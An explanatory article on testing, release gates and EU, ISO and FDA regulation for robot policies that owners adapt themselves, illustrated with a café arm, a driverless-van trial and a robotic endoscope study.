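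Collecting proper rollouts takes longer than the adaptation. If the mug policy succeeds 90% of the time, getting 19 successes takes about 21 attempts, or 1.4 hours. Getting 99 takes about 110 attempts, or 7.4 hours. During those attempts the monitor has no valid threshold, so someone has to watch the arm.

The café owner may need a new threshold, even though SAFE did fairly well on new tasks without recalibration. The "unseen" LIBERO tasks in *SAFE* were new only to the detector. The policies had already trained on LIBERO, and their weights stayed fixed. In the café, both the task and the policy change. Even if the owner adapts the robot by showing it a recording, the extra input can change the internal signals that the detector uses.

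If the adapted policy's scores run higher than before, an outdated threshold will cause false alarms, which the owner will soon notice. If the scores run lower, the monitor will miss failures while appearing to work perfectly. The owner can test for missed failures by staging a few harmless ones, such as moving the rack or loosening a mug from the gripper, and checking that the alarm goes off.

Fine-tuning the policy should have less effect on verifiers that don't use its internal signals. CoVer's score depends only on the images, the instruction and the actions, so fine-tuning the policy doesn't change the score CoVer gives a particular action in the same situation. CoVer may still score actions inaccurately on a task unlike its training data. Kwok and colleagues report that an earlier verifier failed to pick the best actions when the instructions differed from those in its training data.

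### Whether a filter can replace validation

A vendor might tell the owner that a good filter makes it unnecessary to validate each new policy, because the filter checks every action and replaces the dangerous ones, whichever policy is running. By this reasoning, an untested policy could at worst fail to load the mugs.

This is nearly true of the arm and the wall, where the filter works for any speed the policy outputs. But that is because the wall is the only hazard, the arm's distance from it is known, and stopping is always safe. In the café, any of these conditions may not hold.

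Suppose the owner teaches the arm to carry full cups to customers, and it swings a cup of hot coffee 40 centimetres above someone's lap. The arm is moving slowly and touches nobody, so a filter for speed and distance allows every action. If the gripper drops the cup, the coffee burns the customer. The owner could add a rule against carrying cups over people, but she would first have to discover that the new policy does this, which is part of validation.

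Stopping can also cause harm. If a hand comes near while the arm is pouring boiling water and the filter freezes the arm, the kettle stays tilted. At 50 millilitres per second, it pours another 150 millilitres in three seconds, which could overflow the cup and scald the hand. The safe response is to tilt the kettle back before stopping. An arm that has pinned a finger against the rack needs to back away, because freezing would keep the finger trapped. Each new task may need its own safe response, which the owner also has to test.

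A filter can also cause task failures. When it slows or diverts the arm, the arm ends up in situations that were not in the policy's demonstrations, which is another source of covariate shift. The arm may hover in front of the rack indefinitely, or drop a mug that it would otherwise have placed. The owner therefore has to test the policy with the filter switched on.

For the hazards it covers, though, a filter can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. To show that the arm hits a hand in fewer than one in 10,000 loads, the owner can test the policy and the filter separately. First, she runs 299 loads with a dummy hand on the counter, and the policy never requests a movement that would hit it. Then she sends the arm towards the dummy 299 times, and the filter stops it every time. Each result supports a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Together they support a collision rate below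 one in 10,000 with at least 90% confidence, after 598 trials instead of tens of thousands.

This calculation holds only if the staged approaches resemble those the policy would make. Steam that hides a hand from the camera may cause both the policy to head for the hand and the filter to miss it. Suppose the policy heads for a hand in 1% of loads and the filter misses 10% of those hands, because steam hides most of them. The arm would then hit someone in one load out of 1,000, or once every five days at 200 loads a day. The owner can reuse the filter's 299 trials for her next policy only if that policy approaches hands in similar ways, and she has to observe it to find out.

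## Deciding whether an adapted robot may be used

After testing, the café owner might have a confidence bound for the mug policy, a folder of simulated rollouts and a filter that has stopped the arm for a dummy hand 299 times. She still has to decide whether the arm may load mugs tomorrow. If she weighs all the results together when she decides, a good result in one test can lead her to excuse a bad one in another.

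Suppose policy A loads 99% of mugs and stops for the dummy in 9 of 10 trials, while policy B loads 85% of mugs and stops in all 10. A has the higher average score, 94.5% to 92.5%, even though it hit the dummy once.

A release gate is a test with a pass mark that the owner fixes in advance, and a policy that fails it can't make up for the failure with scores on other tests. A gate that allows no contact with the dummy rules out policy A, even though A loads more mugs. The pass mark also has to be one that a good policy can usually meet.

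### Faults that more demonstrations can't repair

In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a release procedure called TRIAGE around such gates. It is for organisations that already own a robot or vehicle and want to adapt a public model to it. The procedure sorts a model's possible faults by what would repair them.

If the robot's sensors don't capture something the task depends on, more data from the same sensors won't help. A policy given a wide image can crop it, so the best policy for the wide image does at least as well as the best policy for the cropped one, however much training either receives. In the café, a side camera can't show whether an opaque mug is half full, so the arm won't learn to tell from fifty more demonstrations filmed with that camera. A camera above the tray might show how full the mug is.

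A policy can also act too late. If it takes 1.5 seconds to produce a plan and the controller sends a command every 10 milliseconds, each plan is 150 commands out of date when it arrives. Fine-tuning on new demonstrations doesn't make the computer faster. It can correct only for the remaining differences, such as unfamiliar objects, lighting or layouts.

TRIAGE therefore has five stages:

1. Compare the sensors each model needs with those on the robot, and exclude any model whose needs the robot can't meet.
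2. Measure the time from camera image to finished plan on the robot's own computer, with its usual software running. Exclude a model if the 95th percentile of these times exceeds a preset deadline.
3. Run the remaining models on ten minutes of local recordings and check that they respond sensibly to the images.
4. Choose the model with the best relevant benchmark score, and keep the runner-up as a challenger.
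5. Fine-tune the chosen model while monitoring it, then test the result in closed loop before release.

A good task score can't replace the sensing gate. In simulated driving, Huang and colleagues cropped the camera image to 60% of its width and height. Two models still covered about as much of their routes as before, but the share of routes with a collision rose from 7% to 40% for one and from 0% to 20% for the other.

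The latency gate matters for a similar reason. One leading model, SimLingo, normally needs about 600 milliseconds to produce a plan. When it was given a 500-millisecond deadline and the simulated car repeated its last command whenever a plan was late, the car collided on 80–90% of routes. It did much better when the camera image sometimes froze but the model kept replanning with the car's current speed and position. The owner should therefore find out both how often her arm's actions are late and what the arm does when they are. Even if the 95th percentile latency is exactly at the deadline, a policy that acts five times a second will be late about once every four seconds.

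The monitoring in stage 5 is meant to catch damage that doesn't show up in the training error. After fine-tuning on 1,000 local images, one model reacted 2.4 times as strongly to darkened images and 3.4 times as strongly to compressed ones as it had before, even though its plans matched human driving more closely. The increase was largest with the smallest dataset, so the problem may be worse for someone with only ten demonstrations. Another model showed no such increase, partly because it had come to rely less on its images. Huang and colleagues detected this by replacing the images with plain grey ones, a test similar to Hochedel and Lalonde's black-image test.

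### The trial on a full-sized van

The researchers then ran all five stages on an electric van with a safety driver at the controls. The van's factory front camera had a field of view of 24.7 degrees. Every camera-based candidate needed at least 64 degrees, so none passed the first gate, and the team added wider cameras.

A new plan had to be ready within 1.2 seconds. In the laboratory, the highest-scoring model, DriveVA, had needed 0.95 seconds on the same type of graphics processor. On the moving van it needed 1.03 seconds of computing, but the full delay from camera image to finished plan was 1.50 seconds, because the system also had to wait for frames, convert them and pass on the result. Five of the six candidates would have met the deadline on computing time alone, but only three met it on the full delay. Other software on the computer also slowed one model, ReCogDrive, whose typical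 computing time rose from 0.741 to 1.334 seconds under the van's standard start-up with three display tools open.

The researchers let five candidates drive a 143-metre route with one right turn, including the two that had failed the latency gate.

| Model | Benchmark score (out of 100) | Latency gate | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 91.2 | Failed | 0 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.4 | Failed | 0 of 5 |
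| DriveVLA-W0 (selected) | 90.3 | Passed | 4 of 5 |
| LTF (challenger) | 84.1 | Passed | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | None | Passed | 5 of 5 |

The gate's verdicts matched the results, but this is weaker support for the gate than it seems. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds, which Huang and colleagues say can't explain five failed trips. LTF still completed all three trips when the researchers delayed its plans by an extra second, and failed only when they added two seconds. On this route, at up to four metres per second, the deadline was stricter than necessary.

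The trial also doesn't show that the ranking picks the best driver. The selected model completed one trip fewer than the challenger, which had a much lower benchmark score, and five trips each are too few to show which is better. Four successes in five give a one-sided 95% lower bound of only 34% on the success rate. That might justify more supervised trips, but not removing the safety driver.

The fine-tuning result matters most for the owner. LTF had completed every trip before adaptation. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,667 local samples, its error on held-out recordings fell and neither offline monitor raised an alarm. But the adapted model drifted out of its lane on both closed-loop trips, after 71 and 73 metres, and the researchers withheld it. If fine-tuning had made no difference and the trips were independent, there would be a 1 in 21 chance that both failures in LTF's seven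 trips came from the adapted model. Failing twice at almost the same place suggests a lasting fault, though the study doesn't identify the cause.

Two trips were enough to stop that release. They would have been far too few to approve one.

### An endoscope that lunged

The same gap between recorded data and physical behaviour appears in a medical setting. In *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent designed policies for inserting a motorised endoscope into an opening. The agent analysed data and wrote code, while people authorised every physical run.

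The agent dropped its first design after offline tests. On validation recordings, the design's average error was slightly higher than a simple network's that imitated the demonstrations (2.654 motor units against 2.619 on one skill, and 19.811 against 19.463 on another). The replacement had lower errors than the simple network on held-out recordings, but a trivial program that ignored the image and copied the previous recorded action had even lower errors. Because consecutive actions are so similar, a low offline error didn't show that a policy could use images to control the robot.

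The agent then combined two existing skills into an insertion policy. One skill steered the endoscope towards a target. Once four predictions in a row called for little bending, a rule pushed the endoscope forward by 16.7 motor units. This rule behaved as intended in replays of recorded data, but the policy failed all 16 attempts on the physical robot, each ending in an emergency stop. The endoscope typically lunged 0.15 seconds after the start, and the policy had not learned to stop on contact.

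A person usually needs longer than 0.15 seconds to see a sudden movement and press a button, so standing beside the emergency stop is not enough protection when the café owner first runs a new policy. The controller has to limit the arm's speed and how abruptly that speed can change. The size of the endoscope's push was known before the first attempt, so a check against a maximum permitted jump could have rejected the policy without a physical run. Ng and colleagues added a limit of this kind to their next policy.

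The failures were later useful for training. Over four generations of a different design, successful insertions rose from 2 to 17 out of 21 attempts. From the third generation on, training used failed attempts as examples of when to stop advancing. A version that learned only from its own successes reached 3 of 21, but it also had different instructions and settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from failures. In a later test on pig tissue, the final policy succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts, while experienced and novice human operators succeeded in every attempt.

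### An order for the mug tests

The owner can order her tests so that each one makes the next less dangerous. The times below are rough guesses for testing one new policy.

| Step | Time | What a failure can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Check the task, arm and cameras on paper | Minutes | A task the vendor forbids, a mug too heavy for the gripper, a camera that can't see the rack |
| Time the policy on the café's computer | Minutes | A policy that reacts too late |
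| Test it on recorded and edited images | Under an hour | A policy that ignores the camera, heads for a pictured hand or treats plates very differently |
| Run it in simulation | Overnight | Some faults that appear only when the policy's own actions determine what it sees |
| Run it slowly behind a screen, with plastic mugs and the filter on | An hour | Lunges, collisions with the rack, a filter that makes the arm stall |
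| Run it at working speed behind the screen, with mugs and plates, by day and in the evening | A day or more | A success rate below the mark, or a lost skill |
| Add a dummy hand and staged faults | Hours to days | A filter or monitor that misses the hazards she has staged |
| Use it under supervision, with staff nearby | The first week | Problems that nobody thought to stage |

Simulation is optional here because it takes a lot of preparation. The earlier steps could fit into one morning and would catch many bad policies before the arm moves.

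If a policy fails, the owner should return to the earliest check that the repair could affect. Adding a demonstration produces a new policy, so she returns to the image tests. Adding a camera also increases the time needed to process images, so she starts again from the paper check. Her error budget has to cover every version of the policy that reaches the physical trials.

She also needs to use her own equipment to calibrate the marks. In the van trial, each of the four models compared with reference ranges from other cities had at least one reading outside them. Since the models had different designs, Huang and colleagues suspected a shared cause, such as how the camera's images were converted. They reported the ranges but didn't exclude any model for falling outside them. This seems reasonable for a research trial, but if an owner relaxes a mark whenever every candidate fails it, her gate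 can never reject them all.

### When teaching makes a changed machine

Even if the arm passes the owner's tests, the law may no longer treat it as the machine she bought. In the EU, the main text will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction moved the date from 14 January.

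The regulation uses the term "substantial modification" for a change that meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has been sold or first used.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- That hazard or risk calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or for further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

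Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. They must reassess it and declare, on their sole responsibility, that it complies.

Teaching the arm to load mugs would probably not count as a substantial modification. If the vendor sells the arm as one that users can teach to handle crockery, it has foreseen the change. Suppose the owner instead teaches the arm to carry boiling water past customers, which the vendor never planned for. She has probably made a substantial modification if protecting the customers requires a presence sensor wired into the arm's safety controller, but probably not if a fixed screen would be enough, even though the hazard is the same.

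A policy can therefore be dangerous without changing the machine's legal status. For example, a policy that drops one in ten mugs on someone's foot may need only more training or a deeper tray. Even if the change is not a "substantial modification", the owner still has to run her tests, because that finding only settles the paperwork.

Someone who substantially modifies their own robot for private use doesn't take on the manufacturer's duties. This exemption doesn't cover the café owner, because she uses her arm for work, but it would cover a neighbour who taught the same arm the same task at home.

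### Rules for machines that learn

The regulation has further requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", but its list of definitions doesn't explain the term. It's unclear whether the term covers an arm that changes only when its owner starts a training run. If a machine is covered, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. According to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the farm machinery trade association CEMA, the manufacturer must consider in its risk assessment how such a machine will behave after sale.

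A program can enforce a movement space by rejecting any command that would take the gripper outside a box-shaped region above the counter. A "defined task" is much harder to enforce because the controller receives only joint angles, and the same movement can put a mug in the rack or a knife within a customer's reach.

Other rules apply whether or not the machine is self-evolving. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. A design that lets the owner teach the policy but not alter the speed filter fits this rule. The machine must also identify the software it needs to run safely and record changes to its software or configuration. A new file of weights clearly belongs in that record. A demonstration supplied as input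 might count as configuration, but the text is unclear on this, so a careful vendor would log every demonstration too.

Self-evolving components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function require an outside assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. A hand detector that kept learning in the café would fall into this category. Keeping the detector fixed may avoid the requirement, and it also lets the owner reuse the detector's test results.

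The EU's AI Act originally added a second set of requirements to these. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including rules on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, about eighteen months after the Machinery Regulation's existing rules start to apply.

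The amendment also clarifies that an AI system used only for convenience or automation isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. The mug policy automates a chore, but it also moves an arm next to people's hands, so the exception could apply. A vendor might argue that the filter stops the arm whatever the policy does. Evidence that the filter works would then matter for the policy's legal category as well as for safety. However, a safety component is high-risk only if the product also requires third-party assessment.

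Detailed technical standards normally help vendors show compliance, but EUROGIP notes that none yet cover AI under the Machinery Regulation. Before the amendment passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to limit their liability by considering the state of science and technology. A vendor who released user-taught policies after only offline tests could find that decision hard to defend, given what happened to the van and the endoscope.

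The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers the robot application, which includes the gripper, objects, surroundings and task. A risk assessment is therefore specific to an application, and a new task means checking whether the old assessment still holds and testing the protective measures that the change affects. Switching from plates to mugs might change a few lines of the assessment, but switching to knives would change most of it.

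The standard doesn't specify how many rollouts a learned policy needs. It is also written for industrial settings, so an arm that serves the public in a café may fall outside its scope, though the owner can still use its method.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Repeating a full legal assessment after every ten demonstrations would make rapid adaptation pointless. Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with AI software that manufacturers want to keep improving. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

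In its guidance for AI software, the FDA asks the manufacturer for a plan that describes the intended changes, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain tumour-detection software on images from new scanners, and commit to a minimum detection rate on a fixed test set. If a retrained version falls below that rate, the company can't release it under the plan. The device must also keep its intended use. The guidance allows for changes that differ from one site to another, which is the closest parallel to a robot that each owner teaches.

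A plan for the café's arm might allow any rigid object under 500 grams, except blades and containers of hot liquid, within a marked space above the counter. It would set the speed and force limits, the number of demonstrations and the checks that every new policy must pass. The vendor would test the adaptation procedure on many of the tasks the plan allows before selling the arm. The owner would then run a short set of local tests for each task.

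This division of work makes sense because the vendor has the resources to run hundreds of test tasks, which the owner lacks, and only the owner can test the robot under her own lamps. The vendor's evidence would also make her few trials more informative. Without such a plan, an owner who must choose between weeks of assessment and none will often choose none.

EU law already leaves some room for adapted robots, since a change that the manufacturer foresaw isn't a substantial modification. But for most machines, the manufacturer assesses its own product, so it could describe a very wide range of tasks without anyone outside the company checking whether its tests cover them.

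### Who writes the range, who tests and who is liable

The vendor knows the adaptation procedure best, but it also earns more from an arm that can legally learn more tasks. A regulator or an independent assessor could refuse a range that the evidence doesn't support. Even an honest vendor would find the range hard to write. "Rigid objects under 500 grams" includes a glass, a full sugar bowl and a phone. A limit on objects also does little to restrict how the arm moves, because the arm could still carry a permitted mug over a baby's head. The range would need rules about where, how fast and near whom the arm may move, preferably ones that a program outside the policy can enforce.

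Medical software is an imperfect precedent because its manufacturer usually decides what to change and can rerun the same test set. A café owner chooses tasks that the vendor has never seen, with equipment, such as her own rack, that isn't in any fixed test set.

Testing is a harder problem. Under an FDA plan, a company with trained staff and a quality system carries out the protocol. In the café, the person running the tests wants the arm working before the lunch rush, so she may judge borderline results generously or skip the evening trials. The arm's software could help by keeping every new policy at low speed until its test record is complete, counting failed versions against the error budget, and sending the video to the vendor. She could still choose the easiest mugs for the tests. An inspector could repeat a sample of tests, but this would sacrifice some of the speed that made adaptation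 attractive.

Responsibility for assessing an adapted robot depends partly on whether its task falls within the range the vendor foresaw. If it does, the vendor remains the manufacturer and is responsible for the arm's conformity. If the owner makes a substantial modification, the European Union's Machinery Regulation gives her the manufacturer's duties for the changed machine, which few café owners could fulfil. Liability law separately determines whether an injured waiter can claim compensation from the owner, the vendor or both.

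A good test log would make it easier to assign responsibility in some cases. If the owner skipped a gate, the log would show it. If she followed the protocol and the arm injured someone during a permitted task, the vendor would have to explain why the policy passed its gates. The hardest case is probably a poor demonstration that passes every gate, because the owner made the recording, but the vendor's procedure turned it into a policy and the vendor's tests missed the fault. A vendor that offers such a plan should say in the contract who bears that risk, before the owner records her first demonstration.
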